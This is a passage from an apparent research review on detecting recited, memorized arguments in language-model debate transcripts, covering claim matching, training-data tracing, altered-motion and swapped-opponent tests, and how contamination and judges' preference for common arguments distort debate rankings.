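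Changing the question helps to tell these kinds of memory apart. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic for exam questions. A model that reasons should be able to handle a paraphrase, and should change its answer when the meaning changes slightly. A model that relies on memory may fail on the paraphrase and may repeat its old answer after the change of meaning. In a debate, rewording the motion would disrupt verbatim recall, but a model could still paraphrase a memorized case. Changing a detail that matters would reveal this. On a topic that nobody has written about, a model could rely only on general patterns.

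Experiments with puzzles show that models keep giving answers that no longer apply. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions they often repeated the familiar solution or a justification that no longer fit. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on riddles and on lookalikes that had no trick. It found that the better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the less likely it was to answer the lookalike correctly. Earlier models showed the same weakness in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), where scores often fell by more than half after subtle changes to elementary school problems. Long chains of reasoning did not seem to help.

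Other evidence suggests that some models do reason. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) discusses a planning puzzle about stacking blocks in which obscure wording hides the familiar problem. Models without special training in reasoning drop to near-zero accuracy on it, while reasoning models keep performing well, apparently because they build an abstract picture of the problem as they go. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a model may be able to work a problem out when the wording is strange and still take a shortcut when the wording looks familiar, as it does in public sets of motions.

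### The black-market argument on two motions

Bilu and colleagues use the black-market argument to show the limits of stock arguments. The black-market argument suits a motion to legalize the organ trade but seems less appropriate for one to legalize polygamy, although both motions would lift a ban.

| Step in the argument | Legalizing organ sales | Legalizing polygamy |
|---|---|---|
| People still want the thing after a ban | A patient who needs a kidney has a strong reason to buy one | Some people live in plural marriages anyway |
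| Illegal sellers supply it | Brokers can pay donors and charge patients | Living in a plural marriage involves no seller |
| Secrecy makes it more dangerous | Surgeons operate without inspection, and a cheated donor can't sue | A spouse may lack legal protection, but no market causes this |
| A legal supply would replace the illegal one | Licensed hospitals could screen donors and care for them afterwards | There is no illegal supply to replace |

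A PRO debater who promises that legal polygamy would put criminal suppliers out of business is reciting a stock argument. A debater who is reasoning might drop it or keep only the part that works. For example, people in unrecognized marriages may be unable to claim an inheritance or a divorce settlement, so recognition would give them rights they lack. This argument keeps the idea of bringing a hidden practice into the open but doesn't depend on a market.

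### Marks of reasoning in a debate

Suppose the organ motion lets only the government buy kidneys and requires doctors to allocate them by medical need. CON's standard warning that rich patients will outbid poor ones no longer applies, because patients don't bid. CON can still argue that most of the sellers will be poor. If the transcript shows a debater giving the warning about bidding anyway, that debater has not used the details of the motion.

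Responding to the opponent is another sign of reasoning, but a relevant reply is weaker evidence than it seems. Orbach and colleagues tried to predict which general claims a speaker had made, given a list of those relevant to the motion and the speaker's side. Choosing the claims that had come up most often in other debates scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect, without using the speech. A method that compared the text of the speech with the claims scored 0.64. A debater could therefore answer the usual objections without listening and often seem responsive. A reply is stronger evidence when it depends on something the opponent did not have to say. For example, if PRO concedes that illegal brokers would continue to operate abroad, a CON debater who is following the debate will use the concession against PRO's promise to end the illegal trade.

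Debaters also have to weigh conflicting claims. Bilu and colleagues mostly chose pairs of claims that people tend to accept together, so that the two sides disagree about which one matters more in the case at hand. On organ sales, PRO can argue that the ban pushes donors into dangerous clinics, and CON can argue that payment pressures people in debt to sell. Both may be right, and the comparison depends on how much of the harm comes from illegality and how much from poverty, since legalization would do little about poverty. On a value motion there may be no correct ranking, but a judge can still check whether the debater gave a reason for theirs and whether that reason fits what both sides have accepted.

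The last sign of reasoning is willingness to drop an argument. A debater can do this before the debate, as with polygamy, or during it, when the opponent shows that a step fails. The puzzle experiments suggest that this is difficult for models, but the result may not apply to debate, because a puzzle has one right answer and a stock argument is often partly right. A debater that keeps using a damaged argument may have judged that it still has some value.

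None of these signs is conclusive. A model may have read an essay that already adapts the argument to polygamy, and a weak debater can misapply an argument it has just invented. The signs are most informative when earlier writers are unlikely to have discussed the detail or concession. Measuring them across many transcripts requires separate methods.

### Whether recall counts as skill

The rules of competitive debate support treating recall as part of the skill. According to the WUDC manual, judges should give no credit for how clever, innovative or interesting an argument is in itself. They should consider how much its conclusion matters to what each side has to prove, and how well it holds up against the replies. An old argument can meet that standard as well as a new one. Bilu and colleagues add, from the study of rhetoric, that effective persuasion starts from what the audience already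 accepts and only then moves to what is controversial. By that view, avoiding every familiar premise would make a debater worse.

Recall is a problem when a researcher wants to use debate results to compare how well models reason. Suppose two models reason equally well, but one has read far more about organ sales. If that model wins and the researcher reports that it reasons better, the report is wrong. The judge may still have been right to pick it, since a well-remembered case can deserve to win the debate.

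In a test of both knowledge and reasoning, it matters whether a model remembers general argument patterns or whole cases. General patterns carry over to new motions, as the 85% match on Bilu and colleagues' later motions suggests. A model that wins on organ sales because it knows when the black-market argument applies should also do well on a motion to ban a drug invented next year, while a model that wins with a memorized case about kidneys may do much worse on that motion. Researchers who want a ranking that holds for new motions can reasonably count knowledge of general patterns as skill, but they should try to keep memorized cases from affecting the score.

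## Detecting recited cases in debate transcripts

A researcher with several hundred transcripts, too many to check by hand, can look for recited cases in four steps. The first is to split each speech into claims, and the second is to search for each claim in a collection of arguments that records when each one appeared. The share of claims with a match, or match rate, means little alone, so the third step is to compare it with the rates for unrelated motions and for human speeches. Even an unusually high rate shows only that the model used familiar material. The last step is therefore to change the motion or the opponent's speech and check whether the model's case changes when it should.

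Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, often for purposes other than detecting recitation, so there is some evidence on how well each works.

### Splitting speeches into claims

Any two speeches against a smartphone ban will resemble each other, so comparing whole speeches is too crude. Researchers usually have a language model list the claims in each speech before comparing them. Lai's program extracted one to four claims from every turn, along with any reason and evidence the speaker gave for each. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion essays by people and by models, using a program that extracted each essay's main argument and the separate sub-arguments supporting it.

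Both studies checked the extraction by hand. A member of Kim's team read 30 essays and found that all 30 extracted main arguments and all 134 sub-arguments were in the text, with no important ones missing. Lai's annotators rated the extraction just under 4 out of 5. On a subset of 30 motions, Lai's program left the reason blank for about a third of the English claims, compared with about 1% for a second program. Missing reasons matter because two debaters can both claim that a ban would fail, but for entirely different reasons.

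The size of a claim also affects whether it matches. "Phones distract pupils" will match something in any collection, while an argument with three linked steps may match nothing. Kim and colleagues chose points that span two to five sentences of an essay, which seems a sensible size for debates too.

### Searching training data for exact wording

The most direct way to detect a recited case is to search the model's training data for the debater's exact words. This is possible only for models whose developers publish that data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces a model's output back to training data containing trillions of tokens.

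*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes how the tool works. The tool splits the output into tokens and, from each token that starts a new word, finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data. For speed, it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows, which lets it look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It trims any match that breaks a word and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

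The review's example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, for which the tool found matching passages such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988." Many people have probably written those words independently, because there are few other ways to state the fact. The same is true of a debater's claim that parents need to be able to reach their children. A match of 50 words would be much stronger evidence of copying than a match of eight, since two writers rarely produce the same 50 words independently.

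Long matches are easy to break, however. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high it ranked the true source. The renamed variables cut long matches into short pieces that also appeared in many other documents. In a speech, replacing "pupils" with "students" throughout a memorized paragraph would have the same effect.

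A long exact match therefore makes copying likely, but a failed search proves very little.

### Matching claims by meaning

To catch reworded arguments, researchers compare their meanings with those of arguments in an existing collection. This could be Kialo's argument trees or OpenDebateEvidence, provided that it records which side each argument supports and when it appeared. Kim and colleagues had a language model label pairs of arguments as equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap or different. Two arguments that sustainable seafood requires people to eat different species counted as a strong overlap, although one also called for more regulation. For most purposes, Kim and colleagues counted both equivalent pairs and strong overlaps as matches.

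To check the model's labels, two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs themselves. The model agreed with each of them on whether a pair matched 93% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (90%). It agreed with them on the exact label only 69% and 63% of the time, so the simple division into matches and non-matches is safer to use.

Using a model to compare every claim in a debate with every document on its topic is expensive. Kim and colleagues paid about $300 to label 294,765 pairs of sub-arguments from 30 debates. A debate in Lai's format contains about 31 claims, and OpenDebateEvidence has about 52,000 documents per topic, so a single debate would require 1.6 million comparisons, or about $1,600 at the same price. It is cheaper to have a program first shortlist the closest candidates using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.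 The program compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. The more expensive model then reads only the shortlist.

Similarity alone is a poor test of copying. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write new questions for other models to debate in a tournament. They could not see the models' training data, so they checked for contamination by comparing each of 100 questions with its top ten web search results. One rule flagged a question if any of three random 50-character pieces of it appeared word for word in a result, and it flagged 2% of the questions. The other flagged a question if its cosine similarity to any result exceeded 0.8, and it flagged 28%. Since a model had only just written the questions, most of that 28% were probably on the same subject as a web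 result, not copied from one. On MMLU, an old and widely published exam benchmark, the two rules flagged 42% and 41%. Arguments on a popular motion would probably produce even more false alarms than new questions, because so many people have written about the same few points.

A matching program can also miss real borrowing. Researchers can measure how often by testing it on speeches whose sources they already know. The Project Debater speeches are an easy test. According to Sternlicht and colleagues, some of them were assembled automatically from arguments that crowd workers had written for an earlier dataset, so a program that searches this dataset should find almost every claim. The debates in *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) would be a harder test, because the six models received related arguments from a supplied dataset and could reword them. R-Debater would be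 harder still, because Li and colleagues designed it to fit old arguments to a new debate instead of reproducing them. If a program finds 95% of the borrowed claims in the first test and 30% in the last, a low match rate for an ordinary chatbot is weak evidence that it isn't borrowing.

### Repetition within a debate

Lai's measure, prior-argument similarity, is an example of embeddings applied to debates. It measures how far a speaker returns to points that someone has already made in the same debate. For each claim *a* in a turn, a program finds the most similar claim *b* from any earlier turn:

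r(a) = max cos(a, b), over all earlier claims b

A turn's score is the average of r(a) over its claims. If a turn has three claims whose closest earlier matches score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its score is 0.7. Under Lai's main embedding model, turns averaged 0.66 in the English debates and 0.71 in the Chinese debates.

The score agrees only weakly with human judgments of repetition. Annotators sorted 200 pairs of claims by how far the later claim repeated the earlier one, and the rank correlation between their labels and the similarity scores was 0.195, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A slower program that reads both claims together reached 0.255. A language model acting as judge reached 0.553, but it was much stricter than the annotators, labeling 167 of the 200 pairs as new when none had that label in the final human judgments.

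High similarity doesn't always indicate repetition, partly because a debater has to mention a claim to attack it. In a separate sample of 200 pairs from the most similar tenth, a language model classified 35% as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements of the earlier point, and 28.5% as plain restatement. Lai therefore uses the similarity score to compare averages over many debates, not to decide whether a particular claim is a repeat.

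To detect recitation, a researcher could keep Lai's formula but compare each claim with a collection of published arguments instead of the debate's earlier turns. This would also give a score to the opening speech, where a memorized case is easiest to deliver. Lai has to leave that speech out because nothing comes before it. But a claim's highest similarity to 50,000 published arguments will usually exceed its highest similarity to 50, so claims on a much-discussed motion would score higher even if the model had memorized nothing. Lai has the same problem as a debate grows longer, and checks the results by comparing each claim with a fixed number of earlier ones, five or ten. Sampling a fixed number of arguments from the collection would serve the same purpose. The collection would also need PRO and CON labels, since a claim and its denial can have similar embeddings. Researchers would need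 new human labels as well, because Lai's annotators judged whether a claim was a repeat, not whether it came from a published source.

### How much matching to expect anyway

Suppose 70% of a model's claims about smartphones match something in the collection. To interpret this figure, the researcher first needs to know how often claims match by chance. One way to estimate this is to compare the same claims with an equally large set of arguments on an unrelated motion, such as one about monetary policy. If 20% of the claims still match, the matching rule is loose or the claims are very general.

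The choice of unrelated motion matters because some arguments recur across motions. A claim that a ban would drive phone use underground might match no arguments about monetary policy but many about alcohol. Comparing against two motions, one that proposes a different ban and one that proposes no ban, would separate stock arguments about bans from arguments specific to smartphones.

Lai made a similar correction by subtracting the similarity between claims from debates on different motions. Under one of the three embedding models, this eliminated the extra repetition in Chinese debates, moving the difference from English from +0.053 to −0.008. When Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, most of the difference under the main embedding model also disappeared. Similarity scores evidently depend on the language as well as the arguments, so the speeches and the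 collection should be in the same language.

The other comparison is with human speeches, since people also repeat themselves and each other. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) measured the overlap between two sets of reviews that the same people wrote on different subjects, and found 58 exact matches. Reviews that Claude Opus wrote in imitation of these people had 11 to 17 exact matches with the originals, and 17 might have looked like copying without the human figure for comparison.

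*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared ordinary writing by people and models with a large collection of web text. Nearly every text from both groups shared at least one 30-character string with the web text, but the models' texts shared more and longer strings. Some of the human overlap came from plagiarism, so the human rate overstates how often writing matches the web by coincidence.

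A fair comparison needs people and models to do the same task. *Value Over Language Model* (2026) does this by pairing each of 200 persuasive essays by people, written on eight prompts, with a model's essay on the same prompt and within 10% of the same length. The length limit matters because a longer speech has more chances to match something. For debates, the expert speeches in the Project Debater collection could serve as the human sample. The researcher would have to remove those speeches, and any arguments taken from them, from the collection being searched, or the speeches would match their own content.

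A third comparison uses publication dates. A model can't have memorized a column that appeared after its training cutoff, so any matches with later columns must come from ideas in wider circulation. The 2024 study of web text applied the same logic to news articles that models wrote about real events from before and after their cutoffs. For a debate, the researcher would split the collection at the cutoff, draw equal numbers of arguments from each part, and compare the match rates. A higher rate for the older part would suggest that the model has memorized particular texts. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because new columns about smartphones mostly repeat old ones.

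### Whether different models make the same arguments

If five models from five companies keep making the same case, they may have learned it from the same training text. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 195 debates from the *New York Times* feature "Room for Debate," with 1,039 contributor essays, and 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, with 448 longer replies. They excluded questions whose answers change quickly. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 without web search. In the basic setup, each model saw only the question and answered it several times. The researchers then picked one representative main argument per model for each debate, giving five model arguments to compare with the human ones.

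They call an argument unique if it matches no other argument from the same group in the same debate. A debate with nine human writers gives each of them more chances to match than five models have, so the researchers calculate what the rate would be in samples of equal size. For a group G and a sample size m, the unique rate is

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ_i [ C(|G| − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ]

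Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, d_i is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction inside the sum is the chance that the rest of the sample, drawn at random, contains no match for argument i.

For example, a set might contain five arguments, of which two match each other and three match nothing. At a sample size of five, the sample always includes both matching arguments, so only the other three count as unique and the rate is 3/5 = 0.6. At a sample size of three, the three unmatched arguments still count fully. Each matching argument is sampled with two of the other four, and three of the six possible pairs leave out its match, so it counts as one half. The rate is then (3 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8. Comparing groups at different sample sizes would therefore be misleading, because the rate can change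 even when the arguments are the same.

| Arguments compared | Unique among people | Unique among models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, 195 *New York Times* debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, 61 *Boston Review* forums | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six most recent *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Sub-arguments, 16 *New York Times* debates in which people and models shared a main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |

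In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Other human writers discussed religious purification, cultural differences in hygiene, and the futility of trying to control suburban life.

The gap is very large, but the design probably exaggerates it. The comparison uses only each model's most typical argument, which leaves out its more unusual essays, while every human essay counts. The newspaper also invited its contributors, and editors of a debate feature have good reason to invite people who disagree. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a match. When only equivalent sub-arguments count, the rates in the last row rise to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models.

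The models also produced more varied arguments when asked to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's own set ranged from 45% (GPT-5.5) to 82% (Gemini), compared with 61.9% for all human writers, calculated in the same way. A typical model still covered only about half of the arguments that people had made. Narrow first answers therefore show a model's default arguments, and a debate test that gives each model one attempt will mostly measure those defaults.

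Convergence doesn't prove recitation, since five capable debaters might all find the strongest argument independently. Kim and colleagues suggest another cause, that developers train models to prefer safe and widely acceptable answers, and they found that automatic evaluators favor common arguments. Their comparison with human arguments is more useful for detecting recitation. In the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one that a human contributor had published there, while only about 38% of the human arguments matched another contributor's, by the researchers' figures. This difference is what one would expect if the models had learned these debates, which ended in 2018 and were public for years before any of the models existed. But a model that picks the most obvious argument would also match a contributor most of the time.

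### A check for memorized discussions

Kim and colleagues tested whether memory of the original discussions could explain the convergence by looking separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. All six appeared after Gemini's training cutoff. Only the latest appeared after the cutoffs for GPT-5.5 and Claude, though another falls right at GPT-5.5's cutoff. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not disclose their cutoffs. As a result, only eight of the 30 pairs of model and forum certainly involve a forum that appeared after the model's training ended.

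In the recent forums, the models' arguments were still much less varied than people's, with 35.6% unique compared with 84.0%. This is evidence against memory of these forums causing all of the convergence. But the gap was 48 percentage points, compared with 60 over all 61 forums, and the models' unique rate was almost twice as high as it was overall. When asked for varied essays, the five models together also recovered a smaller share of the distinct human arguments in the recent forums (53.8%) than over all the forums (63.1%). All three differences are what one would expect if memory caused part of the convergence.

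Six forums are too few to tell whether these differences are real. Each has five model arguments, for a total of 30, so 35.6% is about 11 unique arguments, compared with the five or six expected at the overall rate. A couple of unusual topics could account for the difference. A better check would use many more forums, include only models with known cutoffs, and compare the same models on older forums with similar topics.

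Remembering a forum might make a model's answers more varied, because a model that had read all the replies would know seven or eight different arguments. It would make different models' answers more similar mainly if they all remembered the same part, such as the lead essay that the replies addressed.

The check covers only the original discussions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorization for the older debates, and even in a forum from February 2026, a model could use stock arguments it had learned elsewhere.

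### Changing the motion

Matching can show that an argument is familiar, but not whether the model adapted it to the debate. To test that, researchers can change the motion so that a familiar argument no longer works. This test doesn't require access to training data, so outsiders can also run it on closed models, although all the evidence available for those models is indirect.

An altered-motion test needs three versions of each motion. The original might be "This house would ban smartphones in schools." The second rewords it without changing its meaning, such as "Schools should not allow pupils to have smartphones." The third changes one detail that matters, such as "This house would ban smartphones in schools and give every pupil a basic phone that can call home." CON can reasonably argue against the first two versions that parents need to reach their children. That argument mostly fails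 against the third, but arguments about enforcement and teachers' time still apply.

Suppose CON uses the worried-parents argument in 18 of 20 debates on the original motion and 17 of 20 on the reworded one. If it also uses the argument in 16 of 20 debates on the altered motion, it is reciting. If the number falls to four, it is adjusting its case to the basic phones. The reworded motion shows how much the number varies when nothing important in the motion has changed. A researcher should also check that the arguments about enforcement remain, since a model could drop the worried-parents argument because the longer motion led it to talk about something else.

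Researchers need to repeat the debate on each version of a motion, because models vary so much from one run to the next that a single debate provides almost no information. Lai ran ten motions three times each. On the motion with the largest difference between Chinese and English debates, the difference was 0.102 in the first run and 0.020 and 0.024 in the other two.

The reworded and altered motions also need checking. Lai checked translated motions with a checklist that would work equally well here. A language model judged whether each translation kept the same actor, proposed action, burden on the debaters, scope and key terms. After corrections and a manual review, 36 of the 355 translations still had at least one flag. A reworded motion should pass on every point, while an altered one should fail only on the point the researcher meant to change.

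Swapping the sides is a more drastic change. An argument that a model uses both for and against a motion may not support either side much. In 26 *New York Times* debates with strongly worded essays on both sides, Kim and colleagues found that essays by models shared 12.7% of their sub-arguments with essays taking the opposite position, compared with 6.5% for essays by people. The models' essays mostly shared definitions and general assessments of how something works. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since both sides of a smartphone debate can accept that phones distract pupils, so the difference from the human rate is more informative than the models' rate alone.

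The main drawback of altered motions is that they take expert time. Someone has to know the standard case well enough to choose a detail that defeats part of it, and the detail rarely defeats all of it. For example, a parent might still want to send a photograph of a doctor's note. The detail should also be one that earlier writers probably haven't discussed.

### Swapping the opponent's speech

A debater can fit its case perfectly to the motion and still ignore its opponent. A researcher can test for this by changing what the opponent said and seeing whether the reply changes.

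The evaluation of Project Debater is a partial precedent. Slonim and colleagues gave 20 people three speeches on each of 78 motions: an opening speech by the system, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by the system, meant to include a rebuttal. The readers rated whether the first speaker was performing decently. In a control version, the researchers replaced the last speech with one the system had produced for a different motion, and the ratings fell significantly.

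The control was mainly there to check that the ratings were meaningful, and it is a lenient test of rebuttal. Readers can tell that a speech about preschool doesn't belong in a debate about surveillance without knowing what the opponent said. A subtler mismatch ran through the experiment, because the human expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person's opening, not the system's. Readers still gave the system an average of at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. This suggests that two speeches on the same motion can look like an exchange even when one of them answers somebody else, though readers rated only the system and may have noticed the mismatch.

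A stricter test keeps the motion and changes only the opponent's speech. The researcher has the same PRO model rebut two different CON speeches on the smartphone ban. Readers who haven't been told which rebuttal answered which speech then try to match them. Guessing would succeed half the time. A success rate of 95% would indicate that the rebuttals depend heavily on what CON said, while 55% would suggest that PRO gives much the same rebuttal whatever CON says.

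The two CON speeches must differ in substance. If both make the usual objections, a PRO model that responds to each speech will still give similar replies, which the test will mistake for recitation. Choosing speeches with an unusual claim helps. For example, one CON speaker might accept that phones distract pupils but argue that a ban would hurt recent immigrants who use theirs to translate lessons. If PRO says nothing about translation and instead rebuts an objection about worried parents that this speaker never raised, it is replying from memory. A single such reply could be an attempt to anticipate CON's next speech, so it is stronger evidence in a closing speech, when CON has no more turns.

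The test is simplest at the first rebuttal, because a speech substituted later may contradict what the same speaker said earlier, and the model may respond to the contradiction. At any stage, readers can match a prepared answer to the right speech if the model merely names the opponent's claim first. Researchers can catch this by changing the opponent's reason while keeping the claim the same. For example, if one CON speaker says a school phone ban would fail because pupils would hide their phones, and another says it would fail because teachers would refuse to enforce it, a PRO debater who promises locked phone storage in both cases has answered only the first speaker.

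## How memorized material changes who wins

A transcript can show that a debater recited a known case, but not that reciting it won the debate. Memorized material can affect the result by giving the debater more to say. It can also affect the judge, which may prefer familiar arguments or already know how an earlier debate ended. The evidence on debaters comes mainly from exam questions, and much of the evidence on judges comes from essays, so the effect on a debate motion like the smartphone ban remains uncertain.

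### Training a debater on the answers

Cao and Zhao came closest to a direct test when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on their 50 exam questions, which came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test. The training raised the model's accuracy on the exam from 50% to 82%, but it didn't help the model beat its original version in debates on the same questions. GPT-4o judged the debates and, after two rounds, could name a winner or ask for another round, up to five. If it still had no winner, PRO won.

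Both versions also debated DeepSeek V3, which had won more debates than any other model in the main tournament.

| Llama 3.1 8B's win rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Against DeepSeek V3, both sides | 17% | 16% |
| Against DeepSeek V3, defending the official answer (PRO) | 22% | 26% |
| Against DeepSeek V3, attacking the official answer (CON) | 12% | 6% |
| Against the original Llama 3.1 8B, both sides | 50% (by definition) | 46% |

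Cao and Zhao conclude that debate exposes shallow memorization, and they highlight the fall from 12% to 6%. Each figure comes from 50 debates, so the fall is a difference of three debates, and the rise from 22% to 26% is a difference of two. Chance could easily produce either. The trained model's 46% win rate comes from 100 debates, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Its true win rate could be as high as 55%, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from memorizing the answers but not a small one.

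The instructions to the debaters are a bigger problem than the sample size. Both sides receive the official answer, because PRO has to know what to defend and CON has to know what to attack. Training taught the model something that the instructions already told both debaters, so it would be surprising if this had helped much. Training a small model on 50 exam questions may also have weakened its speeches, which could hide a benefit from whatever it remembered. Training another copy on 50 unrelated questions would have shown whether this happened.

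On a public policy motion, a debater benefits from remembering the arguments for its side, which the instructions don't supply. A debater trained on fifty columns about smartphones in schools could therefore gain much more from memorization than the trained Llama did.

The result also may not hold for larger models. *Beyond the Black Box* describes research in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination than smaller ones, and other work in which approximate copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean copies. Neither involved debates, but current models are far larger than Llama 3.1 8B and have mostly read approximate versions of the cases they argue.

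In Li and colleagues' earlier comparison of debating systems, pasting old speeches into a model's instructions didn't make its own speeches more convincing. This suggests that memorized material may not help a model win, but that system received the speeches at the time of the debate. A model that learned them in training might use them more smoothly.

### Why a ranking can hide contamination

Leaked answers raise exam scores, and a jump as large as Llama's is hard to miss. Average debate win rates can't show a similar rise, because every win for one model is a loss for another. The average stays at 50% no matter how much all the models improve.

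Bradley-Terry ratings have the same limitation. Suppose that a model's rating on a set of motions is the sum of its general debating strength, s, and its gain from memorized material, m. The chance that model A beats model B depends on

r_A − r_B = (s_A − s_B) + (m_A − m_B)

If both models gain equally, the second bracket is zero. A model with a general advantage of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when neither model has read about the motions, and still wins 62% when each has gained a full point from reading. The ranking remains correct, but the speeches now come partly from memory, so a researcher could no longer cite them as evidence that either model can build a case by itself.

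The gaps between Bradley-Terry ratings predict who will win, so the overall level of the ratings means little. When Cao and Zhao added the trained Llama to their table, the ratings of nine of the eleven existing models rose by 23 or 24 points, although none of those models had changed. The gaps between most of the models barely moved.

Shared exposure is probably common. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested whether six leading models could fill in missing parts of questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. On average, 72.5% of the sampled questions showed signs of memorization. But the models depended on memory to different degrees. Most lost accuracy when the questions were asked less directly, while DeepSeek-R1 lost very little. Two models trained on the same columns about smartphones can benefit from them by different amounts, in which case the gains don't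 cancel.

Unequal gains distort the ranking, sometimes in ways that can't be seen in the final rating. Suppose that A and B are equally good debaters, but A has a gain of 1 on half of the motions because it has read more about them. A wins 73% of the debates on those motions, 50% of the rest and about 62% overall. A single rating puts A ahead by 0.47, which understates its lead on the familiar motions and wrongly implies that it would also lead on new ones.

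Memorized material can distort results even when both models have had equal exposure to it. If both open with much the same memorized case, the better reasoner has fewer chances to pull ahead, and its win rate may drift toward 50%. The two models would then look similar in strength even though one reasons better.

Debates against people can reveal gains that all the models share. Human debaters don't improve when a developer adds more opinion columns to a model's training data, so contamination that helps every model equally should raise the models' win rates against people. Better reasoning would also raise those win rates, so an increase alone doesn't show contamination.

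### Judges that prefer common arguments

A recited case usually consists of common arguments, which automatic judges seem to rate highly. Kim and colleagues, who found that models' essays converge on far fewer arguments than people's, also tested how six evaluators rate common and rare arguments. Three are reward models, which give a text a score meant to predict people's preferences. The other three are language models with judging instructions. One compares two essays on general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, one uses a checklist written for the question, and one rates 15 aspects of argument quality.

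An essay's main argument counted as common if another essay from the same group, human or model, made it about the same question. The analysis covered the 102 debates in which both groups had produced common and rare arguments. An evaluator favored common arguments in a debate if they won more than half of its comparisons there.

| Evaluator | Debates favoring common arguments, human essays | Debates favoring common arguments, model essays |
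|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| General comparison (model judge) | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Checklist (model judge) | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Argument quality (model judge) | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Creative writing (reward model) | 59.3% | 61.8% |

All twelve percentages are above 50%, and all but one (59.3%) are statistically significant. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the three model judges all ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and all six evaluators, none of them human, saw essays from the same debates.

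The preference for common arguments doesn't seem to come only from better writing. Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM still favored them in 63% to 82% of debates when scoring a bare statement of the main argument instead of the whole essay. But an argument may be common because it is good, so a judge may be right to prefer it.

The study also measured how common an argument was among the essays, not how often it appeared in the evaluators' training data. It therefore shows that these evaluators reward the kind of argument a model would make when reciting memorized material, but not that they do so because the argument was in their training data. Testing that explanation would require rare and common arguments that people had rated as equally strong.

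The advantage could be smaller in a debate than in an essay, because a debater has an opponent. The opponent has probably prepared for a common argument and may not answer an unusual one. A judge that favors the familiar argument may also favor the familiar reply, and the two preferences could offset each other.

Much of this bias should cancel when two models debate, because both tend to make common arguments. When a model debates a person, the bias should help the model, and other factors help it too. Kim and colleagues compared 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model made the same main argument. Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM favored the model's essays in every debate, and the three model judges favored them in about 89% to 96%. Only the creative-writing evaluator was evenly split. An automatic judge could therefore overstate how well models do against people even on a motion that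 nobody has written about.

### Judges that may know the result

A model judge's training data may include the official results in *DebateBench* or the ratings of the Project Debater speeches, which can make the model appear better at judging debates than it is.

The first models tested on *DebateBench* showed no sign of having memorized the results. Tiwari and colleagues asked o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to rank the four teams in each debate, and on average the models put each team about one place away from its official position, compared with 1.25 places for a random order. Their predicted scores for individual speeches were within five points of the official ones about 70% of the time. The official scores vary so little that giving every speech 80, which is close to the average, would do better. It would be within five points about 94% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve.

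A newer model that does much better might have learned to judge or just memorized the results. Comparing its accuracy on tournaments from before and after its training cutoff would help distinguish the two. This matters because researchers use such tests to choose judges. A judge that gets the 2020 results right from memory may be a poor choice for a debate between two new models, whose speeches it has never seen.

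With such a judge, knowing an old result does less damage. It might make the judge favor the side that won, but if the models swap sides, each gets that benefit once.

To test a judge that had seen the answers, Cao and Zhao used the Llama model trained on the 50 exam questions to judge 600 debates among four other models. It ranked the debaters in the same order as five of the six other judges. The exception was Mistral 7B, which often failed to give its verdict in the required form. The best debater won 169 debates under the trained judge and 167 under the original Llama, and the worst won 117 and 127, respectively.

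This is weaker evidence of a fair judge than it seems. A judge that has memorized the official answers should favor PRO, but every debater argued PRO in half of its debates, so this bias would hardly affect their ranking, especially since the four debaters differed widely in strength. A more useful measure would be the share of debates PRO won before and after the judge was trained, which can't be calculated from each debater's totals.

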